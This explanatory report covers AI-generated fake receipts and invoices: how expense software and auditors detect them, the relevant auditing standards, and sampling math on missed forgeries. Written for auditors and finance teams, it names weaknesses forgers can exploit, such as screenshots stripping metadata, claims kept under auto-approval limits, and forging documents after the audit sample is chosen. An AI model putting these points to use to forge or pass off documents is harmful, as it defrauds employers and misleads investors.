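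Since July 2026, outside companies have been able to send images to OpenAI's checker automatically. OpenAI limits the number of checks and currently excludes commercial fraud prevention from its programme for higher limits, so an expense company that handles millions of receipts a month probably could not check them all.

If an employee asks ChatGPT to straighten a photograph of a genuine receipt, or to translate one from Japanese, the new image could carry both marks. A mark shows that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but not how, so the employer still has to ask what was changed. A receipt without a mark isn't necessarily genuine, and the missing mark is no evidence that it is.

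### Image classifiers

Classifiers examine the picture itself, so they can still work when the metadata is gone. SAP Concur sells Verify, an auditing service that adds to its expense software. According to SAP Concur's *Fake Receipts 2.0*, Verify combines metadata checks with a model trained on past receipts, including confirmed AI-made ones. It has flagged about 1% of the receipts it reviewed as possibly AI-made.

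If Verify flags 1% of all receipts, it cannot be flagging much more than 1% of the genuine ones, because nearly all receipts are genuine. But a rate that low may mean that it misses most fakes. SAP Concur says it now finds 18 times as many fakes as it did with earlier checks, which looked only for known receipt-making websites. That compares the number of flags under each method, so it doesn't show what share of fakes Verify catches.

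Expensify, which sells expense software mainly to smaller businesses, told the New York Times that it detected hundreds of AI-made receipts a month among the millions it processed, according to The Star. That is less than 0.1%, at most a tenth of SAP Concur's share. The difference may be due to their customers, or SAP Concur may catch more fakes or wrongly flag more genuine receipts. Neither company has published the error rates needed to tell which.

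Veryfi, which sells receipt-reading software, has a classifier that separates printed receipts from phone screenshots and photographs of a monitor. This could catch the salesman's attempt to remove the metadata, unless he prints the fake and photographs the paper. But a screenshot is weak evidence of fraud, because some honest employees get their taxi receipts only in an app. Veryfi's *The Curious Case of the Fraudulent Receipt* says customers can decide how much each clue counts towards a fraud score, so one employer might question a screenshot that another would accept.

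None of these companies' descriptions gives both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and none mentions an independent test. Zhang, Wu, Fu and their colleagues did not test the companies' products, so their experiments cannot confirm or refute the companies' claims.

### Sums and merchants

Software next reads the text. AppZen checks that the figures agree, looks for missing details and compares the receipt with genuine ones from the same merchant. In *The AI-generated fraud threat* (Nam), Expensify's applied AI lead describes similar arithmetic checks, as well as comparisons with usual prices and a search for "too-perfect" layouts.

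To pass, the salesman needs a tool that calculates the total before drawing it, and a real receipt from the restaurant to copy. Comparing receipts with genuine ones should work best for hotel and coffee chains, because an expense company sees many of their bills. The system may have no earlier receipts from a small restaurant. If a restaurant has just replaced its till, an honest customer's receipt will look different from the old ones. Veryfi's software warns about repeated items, such as the same burger appearing twice, though two people may have ordered the same thing.

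SAP Concur has also developed a check that runs before an employee submits a claim. According to SAP Concur's *AI Use Cases for Travel & Expense*, it looks for missing details, duplicates and differences between the receipt and the claim, then suggests corrections. In *Pre-submit receipt check*, on the company's community site, juliadama explains that the suggestions do not block a claim and that employees can dismiss them. The check spares honest employees from having a claim sent back over a mistyped date, but it could also help a forger find and fix mistakes before submitting. Ramp hides its AI reviewer's assessments from employees, which gives forgers less help but also makes it harder for honest employees to correct mistakes.

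### Duplicates and shared layouts

A forger who reuses a prompt may get receipts with the same waiter or the same dishes in the same order. AppZen looks for such repetition, and Expensify compares receipts across employees, which can expose colleagues who share a fake. A forger can avoid these matches by asking for a new restaurant, waiter and layout each time, which now takes almost no more work than reusing a receipt.

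Two colleagues who split a dinner bill may honestly submit the same receipt, each claiming half. Monthly phone bills also look almost identical. A reviewer can resolve either case quickly by comparing the two claims, as long as the software shows why it flagged them.

### Trips and past claims

Navan sells both travel booking and expense software, so it can compare a claim with the employee's trip. *How Smart Finance Teams Maximize Efficiency and Minimize Risk* (Long, 2026) gives the example of a claim for a dinner in Chicago on a day when travel records put the employee in Dallas. AppZen once found a batch of AI-made hotel and airfare receipts from Bangkok, where the employee had never been.

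A salesman can pass a location check by inventing a dinner in a city he really visited. The check still limits him to days when he travelled, and his employer can cap what it pays for each dinner. Honest employees can also trigger the check, for example by driving to another city to see a client. Expensify looks for expenses in different cities on the same day, which a traveller can have just by buying lunch while changing planes.

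Other checks look at an employee's claims over several months. AppZen looks for repeated claims just under a limit and for people who spend more than their colleagues. Expensify looks for a rush of claims just before the end of the month. These checks do not depend on how good the forgery is, but they can also flag honest employees, such as a salesman who has many clients and files his claims late in the month.

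In September 2025 AppZen was using such patterns to choose which receipts to check for signs that a chatbot had made them. It might therefore never have run that check on receipts from a forger whose claims looked ordinary.

### Why small claims go through unseen

A receipt that passes the automatic checks often gets no human review. Navan's software approves 75% of expenses automatically on average, according to Long. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* gives the example of letting Ramp's AI reviewer approve expenses under $1,000. That limit is about ten times the average amount on AI-made receipts in AppZen's data.

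The limit makes sense for any single claim. A ten-minute review by a $40-an-hour employee costs nearly $7. If one $100 claim in 1,000 is false, leaving a claim unreviewed loses 10 cents on average. Even if the reviewer recognised every fake, reviewing would pay for itself only if at least one claim in 15 were false.

But an employee who learns the limit can repeatedly claim less than it. Two invented $95 dinners a month come to $2,280 a year. A company can counter this by reviewing some small claims at random. If it reviews 5% of them, it has a 71% chance of picking at least one of the 24 fake dinners over a year. If reviewers recognise only half of the fakes they see, the chance of catching the employee falls to 46%. Random review deters people mainly when the reviewer can check something besides the receipt image.

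Ramp says in its *Policy Agent Overview* that early customers of its AI reviewer cut manual reviews by about 85% "while maintaining 99%+ accuracy". The overview does not define accuracy. If the 99% figure measures how often human reviewers agreed with the software, approving a fake that deceived both would count as a correct decision.

### New rules for employees

CT Employment Law Blog (2026) recommends that expense policies name AI-made receipts and make submitting any fabricated receipt grounds for dismissal. Accounting Today's *How to tackle the rise of AI-generated receipts* also recommends requiring approval before large purchases and warning employees that the company will recover money paid for fake claims. Such rules may deter employees who see a fake receipt as a minor shortcut, but they make false alarms more serious. SAP Concur recommends telling employees why their receipt was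 questioned and giving them an easy way to respond.

A workable procedure for lost receipts gives employees one less reason to forge them. According to Ramp's *What to do if you're missing a receipt*, a cardholder can report that they can't provide a receipt, and the purchase then goes through the employer's usual approval process.

Company cards remove more of the need for a receipt, because the payment record does not come from the employee. According to Ramp's *Receipt verification*, a receipt for a card purchase must match the payment in amount and in either date or merchant. The salesman's invented dinner had no matching payment, but he asked for reimbursement, and Ramp's flag for receipts that do not match a transaction does not cover reimbursements. Even with a company card, he could buy a $95 gift card at a restaurant and use a fake receipt to pass it off as a meal.

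Many employees seem to want company cards. Emburse, which sells them, reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who prefer one rose from 45% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, though different polling companies ran the two surveys. Emburse also argues that faster reimbursement would reduce fraud. Among Americans who admitted claiming personal purchases, 51% had paid fees or interest while waiting for reimbursement. This does not show that slow payment leads people to cheat, because there is no matching figure for employees who had not made such claims.

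With a fixed allowance, the employer pays a set amount for meals on each day of travel, such as $70, whatever the employee spends. Employees gain nothing by inventing a dinner, so they don't need to submit meal receipts. The employer only has to confirm that they travelled, which it can do from its own booking records. However, it pays the full $70 even to someone who only eats a sandwich, and employees have a reason to add a day to a trip.

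An employer can instead stop asking for receipts below a certain amount, such as $25. That saves work and gives up evidence that was already weak, but an employee can still claim for a taxi he never took. Without a receipt, according to a forum answer from Ramp, there is also no fully reliable automated way to tell whether a reimbursement claim repeats a purchase already made on a company card. The employer then has to rely on limits on each person's total claims.

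## What auditing rules say about whether a document is genuine

The international fraud standard, ISA 240, has long let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. In March 2025 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, voted to remove that permission. The board had been studying the fraud standard since 2020, mainly because of corporate scandals, well before OpenAI released its image model in the same month as the vote. Auditors use the IAASB's standards in more than 130 jurisdictions, according to its fact sheet on the revision, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*.

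The revised ISA 240 still doesn't require auditors to search for forgeries. They must investigate a document only if something makes them doubt that it is genuine. For audits of US-listed companies, the PCAOB requires somewhat more when documents are electronic.

| Rule | Applies to periods beginning | What it means for a document's authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 240 (Revised), on fraud | On or after 15 December 2026 | The auditor must investigate if a document appears not to be genuine |
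| ISA 200, paragraph A24, on the auditor's general objectives | In force, but the IAASB proposes to change it | The auditor may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them |
| ISA 500, on evidence, as proposed in August 2026 | No date yet | The auditor must evaluate whether information is reliable, which includes whether it is authentic |
| AS 1105, paragraph .10A (PCAOB) | On or after 15 December 2025 | The auditor must learn where electronic documents came from, and test either the documents or the company's controls over them |

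### The permission to accept documents as genuine

The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), prepared by its staff, summarises the 89 responses to the draft of its new fraud standard. Accounting firms and professional bodies generally wanted to keep the sentence about accepting documents as genuine. They feared that removing it while adding guidance on authenticity would appear to extend the auditor's duties. Regulators generally wanted the IAASB to also remove the same idea from ISA 200, which describes the auditor's work in general.

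The IAASB revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, to remove the sentence that lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. It left its general standard, ISA 200, to a later project, so the sentence remains in paragraph A24 of that standard. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which supervises the IAASB, confirmed this in April 2026 (PIOB, 2026). When auditors start working under the revised fraud standard on 15 December 2026, the general standard will still contain the permission.

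The two standards conflict less than this suggests. Paragraph A24 is application material, which explains requirements but does not create them. The revised ISA 240 still lets an auditor rely on a document that gives no cause for doubt, so removing the sentence changed the standard's emphasis more than the work it requires.

The IAASB also dropped references to the auditor's past experience of managers' honesty, because it wanted auditors to approach each year's audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". But it rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset" and avoided verbs such as "challenge" and "question", to keep an ordinary audit distinct from a forensic one.

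For a company with a calendar financial year, the first audit under the revised standard will cover 2027 and probably finish in early 2028. Firms may adopt the standard sooner, according to *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026), a client guide from the accounting firm Crowe. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council published its own version on 30 April 2026, according to Integra International's *Audit & Accounting Alert Newsletter* (2026).

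### When a document looks wrong

Under paragraph 22 of the new fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, auditors must investigate further if they come to believe that a document may not be authentic, or if someone appears to have changed its terms without telling them. Paragraph A35 adds that they need not carry out procedures designed specifically to find such problems. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025) reproduces the standard in full.

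Suppose a furniture maker's accounts include a $400,000 fee to a design consultancy. The auditor asks for the invoice, and the finance director emails a PDF. If the invoice agrees with the ledger and nothing about it seems odd, paragraph 22 requires nothing more. But if its invoice number is lower than the one on an invoice the consultancy sent three months earlier, the auditor has a reason to doubt the document and must follow up.

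The standard gives ten examples of warning signs. Several concern the document's appearance, such as an unexpected logo or address, a change of font, or missing information. A forger who edits a genuine PDF keeps nearly all of these details intact. Another sign is an electronic document last edited after it was supposedly final. The edit date could expose a careless forger, but a screenshot may remove it.

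Comparing the document with other information can reveal further signs, such as duplicate serial numbers, unusual prices, and references that differ from those on other invoices. These signs can expose even a visually perfect fake, because the forger has to know what the other documents contain to avoid them. An employee faking a restaurant receipt usually doesn't know the restaurant's numbering. But a finance director has the supplier's earlier invoices on file, and could have a coding agent read them all and choose a plausible next number.

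An auditor who doubts that a document is genuine can choose among several suggested steps: questioning managers, contacting the third party directly, bringing in an expert, or using software that checks authenticity. Questioning the finance director is a poor choice if he forged the invoice, because he could say that the consultancy had changed its numbering system and produce another invoice within minutes. The consultancy is a better source, as long as it exists and the auditor finds its contact details independently.

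Software may not be able to show whether a document is genuine either. Detectors did little better than chance on single-number edits made with GPT-Image-2, so an investigation should not end just because a detector finds nothing.

If further work indicates that a document is false, the auditor may conclude that it is a sign of fraud, and must then learn enough to judge how it affects the audit. The IAASB lets auditors drop a case at that point if it is "clearly inconsequential". One false $95 dinner claim by a salesman at a large company would probably qualify.

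A fake expense receipt from the chief executive would probably be material to the audit. Under ISA 240, even a small fraud by senior management ordinarily counts as material because it raises doubts about the people who run the company's controls. The auditor may also have relied on the chief executive's explanations elsewhere in the accounts. AI-made expense receipts therefore matter to an external audit mainly when they come from people senior enough to influence the accounts.

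### The proposed evidence standard

The IAASB is also rewriting ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. It consulted on a first draft in 2022, then paused the project and widened it. On 5 August 2026 it released new drafts of ISA 500 and two related standards (IAASB, 2026). The consultation closes on 15 December (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). The revised fraud standard starts to apply from the same date.

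Auditors must now "consider" whether information is reliable. The draft would require them to "evaluate" its reliability, according to *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) from XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter. The draft lists authenticity as one attribute of reliable information, along with accuracy, completeness, credibility and absence of bias. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it.

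The change from "consider" to "evaluate" could affect how inspectors review an audit. An auditor can consider whether the consultancy's invoice is genuine without leaving a record, but an evaluation should end in a judgement that the auditor can write down and an inspector can later question. XRB expects auditors to spend more time documenting such judgements and, in some audits, gathering evidence that information is reliable. It also expects proportionately higher costs for small firms.

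The same package would amend the surviving sentence in ISA 200. In April the PIOB understood that the IAASB would replace it with wording that sets an expectation that auditors do some work on authenticity. XRB's August summary describes the amendment only as bringing ISA 200 into line with the other two standards. For an invoice that looks normal, the amendment would make a real difference only if it set a clear expectation of such work, rather than merely deleting the sentence.

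Another proposal could reduce the number of documents that auditors inspect. Auditors must currently perform substantive procedures (direct tests for errors, such as vouching) on every material type of transaction and balance. The IAASB proposes to drop that rule and rely more on the auditor's assessment of where the risks are. If an auditor saw no risk of material misstatement in the furniture maker's consultancy fees, she might not ask for any of the invoices.

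That could be a sensible use of time, since a quick look at a PDF proves less than it once did. But it would make the risk assessment more important, because a manager who kept false fees close to the previous year's level could make the whole category seem not worth testing. The draft partly guards against this by requiring auditors to reconsider near the end whether they have enough evidence.

FinCEN's 2024 alert gave American banks specific warning signs for AI-generated pictures. The IAASB, by contrast, has deliberately avoided rules for particular technologies, and its drafts rely on general principles. This is sensible because a rule that required a particular detector could be out of date before it took effect. The drawback is that firms must decide for themselves how much checking is enough while competing with each other on price.

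The IAASB aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). It set the revised fraud standard's effective date about 21 months after approving it. With the same interval, the new evidence rules would take effect in the second half of 2029.

### The American rules on electronic documents

Much like the international standards, the PCAOB's AS 1105 does not require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it does require them to change or add procedures if conditions suggest that a document is not genuine.

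The new paragraph .10A applies even when nothing looks suspicious. It covers information that a company received from outside and gave to the auditor in electronic form, such as a customer's purchase order or a shipping document. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) reproduces the paragraph's two steps. The auditor must understand where the company got the information and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls over how the company handles it.

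The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from Wisconsin's accountants' institute, WICPA. For companies that follow the calendar year, it covers the audits of their 2026 accounts, which are now under way.

If the furniture maker were listed in the US, its auditor would ask how the company received the consultancy's invoice. Suppose it came by email to a shared accounts mailbox, and a program copied it into the payment system. The auditor could compare the PDF from the finance director with the original email attachment. If the consultancy had billed $40,000 and the director had added a zero, the two files would differ. She could instead test whether the system prevents staff from changing stored invoices.

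The comparison is less useful if the director invented the consultancy. He could set up an outside email address and send the false invoice to the accounts mailbox. The file the auditor sees would then match the one the company received, because nobody inside the company would have modified it. The first step might still expose him, for example if the sender's web address was only a week old, but the paragraph does not include that check.

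Paragraph .10A therefore protects better against altered documents than against invented ones. It would also do little to stop a fake receipt that an employee photographs and uploads, because the company may keep the photograph exactly as it arrived. Testing controls is less useful when the suspect is a senior manager because, as ISA 240 warns, managers are often able to override controls that everyone else must follow.

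The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the audit standards for most private American companies, published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) describes the aid's two parts, one on companies that use AI in their financial reporting and one on auditors who use it in their own work. The aid covers risks such as biased data and hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact.

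Most of those risks come from a company's own honest use of AI. A program that reads invoices into the ledger might record a genuine $40,000 invoice as $400,000. An auditor could find that error by looking at the invoice, but looking at it would not help if someone had used AI to forge it. The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating evidence when a company uses AI, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

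A separate AICPA standard probably does more to counter forged bank statements, although it isn't about AI. WICPA's *New AICPA standard enhances audit procedures* (2026) reports that auditors will have to confirm cash directly with whoever holds it, except under certain conditions.

### How much an auditor should verify

Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells audit software, urges internal auditors in *AI generated audit evidence* (2026) to assume that evidence may be synthetic until they have proved it authentic "mathematically and procedurally". It recommends examining files' metadata and origin, and checking claims through a separate channel. An opinion article in Accounting Today, *Auditing in the age of AI fakes*, argues instead that auditors are not forensic laboratories, that an audit would collapse if they had to validate every file in depth, and that they should use data analysis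 to find the riskiest 2–5%.

The disagreement arises partly because Wolters Kluwer is advising internal auditors, while Accounting Today has external auditors in mind. Internal auditors work for the company all year and can search its mailboxes, interview staff, and return next month if an answer seems wrong. Wolters Kluwer's advice is less practical for an external audit team, which is limited by a deadline and a fee and depends on the company for most of its access.

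Even internal auditors could not require mathematical proof of authenticity for every document. Such proof requires something like a digital signature from the issuer, which most taxi receipts and many supplier invoices lack. An auditor who rejected everything without it would reject much of the genuine evidence in an ordinary company.

Checking every document by other means would be slow. In the FRC's comparison of audit firms, the sample for one high-risk balance was 71 to 79 items, so an audit with ten such balances would involve about 750 documents. If an auditor took 20 minutes to examine each file, find the issuer's contact details independently and send a query, the work would take 250 hours, not counting follow-up on missing replies. Checking 5% of the documents this way would take under 13 hours.

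But Accounting Today does not make clear what the 2–5% is a share of, so the moderate position could involve almost no extra work or a great deal. If it means the documents an auditor already inspects, she would check only two to four of the 75 or so invoices in one sample. If it means the whole ledger, she would check 126 to 315 invoices for a balance made up of 6,300, which is more than the entire sample.

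The article's method of choosing items would flag rare transactions, duplicate purchase orders and entries with odd timing, but a careful forger can make the entries look ordinary as well as the documents. The article also recommends trusting "gut feel" when a document seems off, but the three experienced reviewers in Ren and colleagues' test didn't identify a single edited PDF from its appearance. Instinct may be more useful for judging people, for example when a finance director under pressure to meet a target becomes evasive about one customer.

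Its list of risky areas is a better guide. It includes cash balances, revenue, debts to suppliers, and the inputs used to value assets, because one false document in these areas could distort the accounts far more than a false expense receipt. An auditor can use the list to choose which documents to check before seeing them, so the choice doesn't depend on the forger making a mistake.

Accounting Today's account of what the rules require is closer to the international standards. The IAASB considered and rejected a suspicious mindset for auditors, and Crowe tells clients that the revised fraud standard does not turn every audit into a forensic investigation. The standard's text supports that reading, though accounting firms also benefit from it because it limits their costs and responsibilities.

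ISA 240 also allows for forensic work where the risk justifies it. The partner in charge must make sure that the team has suitable skills, and the guidance lists assessing authenticity among the forensic skills that may help. In the US, auditors who check only the documents that seem risky could fall short of paragraph .10A, which also applies to electronic documents that look ordinary. But they do not have to examine every PDF, because the paragraph allows tests of controls.

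The risk of liability gives audit firms reasons to do more, but also a reason not to examine documents too closely. Claims against auditors are fairly rare but exceptionally expensive, according to the Journal of Accountancy. However, a firm deceived by an excellent forgery has a reasonable defence. ISA 240 lists forgery among the reasons a properly performed audit can still miss fraud, and the FRC's *Description of the auditor's responsibilities for the audit of the financial statements* states that an audit gives a high level of assurance but no guarantee.

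That defence has limits, because ISA 240 also states that the difficulty of finding fraud does not justify accepting less than persuasive evidence. A firm that overlooked a duplicate invoice number would have a weak defence, however good the fake looked. Firms may also find it harder to argue that they had no reason to doubt a document as more people learn how cheap forgery is. The PIOB notes that scandals involving falsified documents have already led people to expect audits to include some checks on authenticity.

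A firm that runs detection software may take on duties and legal risk that a firm without it avoids. A detector with Claude Sonnet 4's 7% false alarm rate on genuine receipts would flag about 50 of 750 genuine documents. Each flag would arguably give the auditor a reason to doubt the document, and so oblige her to investigate under paragraph 22. If she ignored a flag on a document that turned out to be fake, the record of that flag could help an investor sue the firm. The proposed ISA 500 should weaken the incentive to avoid detection software, because auditors would have to evaluate reliability whether or not anything had raised a doubt.

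## What a sample proves when its documents may be forged

Auditing rules mostly rely on auditors to notice when a document looks false. How often they spot forgeries determines what they can conclude about the thousands of entries outside their sample.

### The chance of finding a false entry

Suppose that a share p of the entries in a ledger is false, and that each false entry has a forged document to support it. An auditor picks an entry at random and inspects its document. If the entry is false, she discovers this with probability d, the detection rate. The chance that her inspection reveals a false entry is therefore pd, and the chance that it reveals nothing is 1 − pd.

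If she inspects n items, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that all of them reveal nothing is (1 − pd)^n. Her chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − pd)^n

If 5% of the entries in a ledger are false and the auditor recognises every forgery she sees (d = 1), a sample of 59 items gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises one forgery in ten (d = 0.1), the same sample gives her a 26% chance, and she needs 598 items to get back to 95%. If she recognises none (d = 0), she will find nothing even if she checks every entry.

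A detection rate of 10% is close to the 10.6% of judgements in which Ren and colleagues' reviewers named a real sign of forgery. Cruder fakes require a much smaller sample. At the 77% detection rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for people looking at wholly generated receipts, 77 items would be enough.

Vets use the same formula to show that a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies it to the fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, with the test's sensitivity in place of d. Vets can estimate that sensitivity by testing animals they know to be infected, and the tapeworm does not adapt to the survey. Auditors have no comparable figure for forged invoices. A forger can also keep changing a fake until it passes a public detector, so a detection rate measured on ordinary fakes probably overstates the chance of catching his.

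### What a clean sample rules out

Most samples turn up no forgery, so auditors mainly need to know how much evidence a clean result provides. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024), the usual method in disease surveys is to assume that the disease is present at some chosen level and then calculate how often a survey would miss it. If a survey would rarely miss it, a clean result is good evidence that the true level is lower.

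If the auditor spots every false entry she checks (d = 1), a ledger with 5% false entries would produce a clean sample of 59 less than 5% of the time, so she can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 5%. If she spots only one in ten (d = 0.1), she can only rule out shares above about 50%. If d is below about 0.05, she can't rule out any share with 95% confidence, because even an entirely false ledger would produce a clean sample more than 5% of the time.

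Meletis and colleagues also describe a second measure, the probability that the disease is absent given a clean survey. It depends on how likely people thought the disease was before the survey. Suppose the auditor starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that 5% of the entries are false and a 90% chance that none are. The last column of the table gives the probability she should still assign to the 5% case after 59 clean items.

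| Detection rate (d) | Chance that 59 items expose a false entry, if 5% are false | Items needed for a 95% chance | Share of false entries that 59 clean items cannot rule out | Suspicion left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 | up to 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 | up to 10% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 598 | up to 50% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough | up to 100% | 10% |

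With perfect inspection, the sample removes almost all of the auditor's suspicion. At a detection rate of 0.1, it removes only about a quarter, even though she has done the same work and her file looks the same.

### What the sampling standards assume

The British sampling standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), requires auditors to choose a sample large enough to make sampling risk acceptably low. Sampling risk is the risk that they reach a different conclusion than if they had applied the same procedure to every item. The rule does not cover non-sampling risk, such as the risk of failing to recognise a forgery.

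The PCAOB's sampling standard gives an example with almost the same numbers as the table. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items, she may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. The formula supports this if she recognises every failure, since a population with a 5% failure rate would give a clean sample only 4.6% of the time. At a detection rate of 0.1, that figure rises to 74%. The example concerns tests of a company's controls, such as whether someone approved a payment. It is sound for that purpose because a missing approval is usually easy to see, but a clean sample of 60 invoices is much weaker evidence that few are forged.

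An appendix to the PCAOB's standard breaks audit risk, the chance that a material misstatement survives the whole audit, into four parts:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

IR is the risk that the misstatement arises, and CR is the risk that the company's own controls miss it. AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests, such as comparing this year's sales with what she would expect, miss it. TD is the risk that the sample of documents misses it. According to a footnote, nonsampling risk is assumed to be negligible in the model because of the audit firm's quality controls.

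Forgery makes that assumption unsafe, but how much this matters depends on the rest of the audit. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, and a material misstatement means that 5% of entries are false. If she has no other evidence, the first three factors are all 1, and the sample alone must reduce the risk to 5%. She therefore inspects 59 items, but if she detects only one in ten of the false entries she inspects, her real risk is 74%.

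If her other tests would miss the misstatement only 10% of the time, the PCAOB's table allows the sample to miss it half the time, so 14 items are enough. At a detection rate of 0.1, those 14 items miss it 93% of the time, but the overall risk of missing it rises only from 5% to about 9%. An auditor with strong evidence from elsewhere therefore loses little when documents become unreliable, provided the other tests do not rely on the same false records.

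The PCAOB's standard, in the version that applies until 15 December 2026, says that firms can make nonsampling risk negligible through planning, supervision and proper conduct of their practice. Those measures help when an auditor is careless or badly trained, but they do little to help a careful auditor detect an invoice on which only the amount has been changed.

### When one tool makes every forgery

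The formula assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to catch the fraud. This is reasonable if 50 employees each fake receipts in their own way, since a check that fails on one may work on another. It is a poor assumption if a finance director makes all the false invoices with one coding agent, because a check that misses one may miss them all.

Suppose one tool made every forgery, and the auditor's check has a 10% chance of catching every fake she examines and a 90% chance of catching none. Her average detection rate is still 0.1, but examining 59 items gives her a 9.5% chance of finding a false entry, not the 26% the formula gives. Checking the entire ledger raises that chance only to 10%, whereas the formula gives 95% for 598 items.

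She also learns less from a clean sample. Her initial suspicion of 10% falls only to 9.1%, because when a dishonest company's sample comes back clean, the most likely explanation is that the check can't detect its forgeries.

Real checks probably fall between these extremes, catching some of a tool's forgeries and missing others. Epidemiologists have a rough correction for similar cases, because animals from one herd tend to resemble each other. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives it as D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items from one group and ρ runs from 0, if the results are unrelated, to 1, if they are identical. Dividing the number of items by D gives the equivalent number of independent items.

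A sample of 598 from the ledger would contain about 30 forgeries. If the check either catches all of them or misses all of them, D is 30 and they provide only as much evidence as one forgery. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much as about two.

An auditor is more likely to catch at least one forgery if the forgeries were made with different tools. If they came from ten tools, and the check had an independent 10% chance of working on each tool, checking every entry would expose at least one forgery 65% of the time.

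Similarity among forgeries also helps the auditor once she has found the first one. Under ISA (UK) 530, auditors who see a common feature in several errors, such as a location or period, may extend their tests to every item with that feature. If one false invoice has an odd font or an impossible tax number, software can search the whole archive for the same mark. The auditor is therefore likely to find either all the forgeries from a single source or none of them.

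This limits what companies gain by replacing samples with software that reads every document. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that extracts figures from every customer statement and reconciles them automatically. It argues that full coverage significantly reduces audit risk by eliminating sampling bias. Full coverage does help catch honest errors, since a sample would probably miss a wrong figure in one statement out of 100,000. But it doesn't help catch an invoice forged to match the ledger, because that invoice passes reconciliation every time.

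### False alarms and second checks

A check that flags 7% of genuine documents would flag about four in a sample of 59 genuine invoices. The auditor has to follow up each flagged invoice before she can report a clean result.

Larger samples make this worse. Suppose she inspects 598 invoices because her detection rate is only 0.1. About 30 are forged, and she flags three of those, along with about 40 genuine ones. Following up all 43 flags takes over 14 hours at 20 minutes each. The flags also barely help her find forgeries, since about 7% of the flagged invoices are forged, compared with 5% of invoices picked at random.

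An auditor who counted every flag as a false entry would make the company look far worse than it is. Disease surveys usually avoid this problem because vets investigate every positive test until they confirm it or show that it was wrong. Meletis and colleagues warn that the usual calculations may not hold without this follow-up.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in auditing. In *Double Checking for Two Error Types*, Raats and Moors (2000) considered an auditor who sometimes misses errors and sometimes flags correct records as errors. Their method has a second auditor, assumed to make no mistakes, recheck part of the sample, then combines both sets of results to estimate the true error rate.

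Suppose one auditor inspects 600 invoices and correctly identifies three as false. A second auditor rechecks 60 of the 597 that the first passed and finds that three of them, or 5%, are false. This suggests that the first auditor missed about 30 false invoices in all and caught about 9% of the total. The estimate is rough, because three out of 60 is compatible with anything from about 6 to about 80 missed invoices, but it is still far more informative than the first auditor's count of three.

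The method depends on the second auditor being right. A more senior colleague who looks at the same PDF will probably miss the same forgery, so the recheck will overstate the first auditor's accuracy. Someone who asks the supplier what it billed comes much closer to the expert that Raats and Moors assume.

### Forging after selection

A dishonest company needs forged documents only for the false entries that the auditor selects. If 315 of the 6,300 invoices in a ledger are false, a sample of 59 will contain about three of them, and the company can wait for the auditor's list before forging those documents.

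Giving auditors forged documents is a practice older than AI. In its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2003), the SEC, the American securities regulator, accused HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation and surgery centres, of overstating its earnings by at least $1.4 billion. According to the complaint, staff hid the false profits by recording equipment and other assets that did not exist. When the auditors questioned one of these assets during the audit of the 2000 accounts, staff took an invoice for a real purchase of about the same amount at another site, altered it to show the site in question, and gave it to the auditors. When the auditors asked for lists of assets, staff regenerated the lists, replacing a vague label with the names of specific items that did not exist. HealthSouth later paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to Accounting Today's *HealthSouth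 to Pay $100M in Deal with SEC*.

Auditors have done the same thing to their own regulator. After the FRC chose two KPMG audits for inspection, KPMG staff gave the inspectors false or misleading meeting minutes and working papers and presented them as records made during the audits. An independent tribunal found misconduct, and KPMG paid a fine of £14.4 million, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022). KPMG itself had reported the matter to the FRC.

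To forge an invoice, HealthSouth's staff needed a real one for roughly the right sum and enough time to alter it. A coding agent removes most of the need for either. An auditor could once put pressure on a forger by asking for documents within the hour, but a forger can now easily produce three invoices in that time.

Making all 315 forgeries in advance would also be cheap, about $3 at a cent each. But waiting lets the forger see which items the auditor already holds and make the new documents agree with them. It also leaves fewer forgeries in the company's files, where an honest colleague might find one, and fewer invented invoice numbers and dates to keep consistent.

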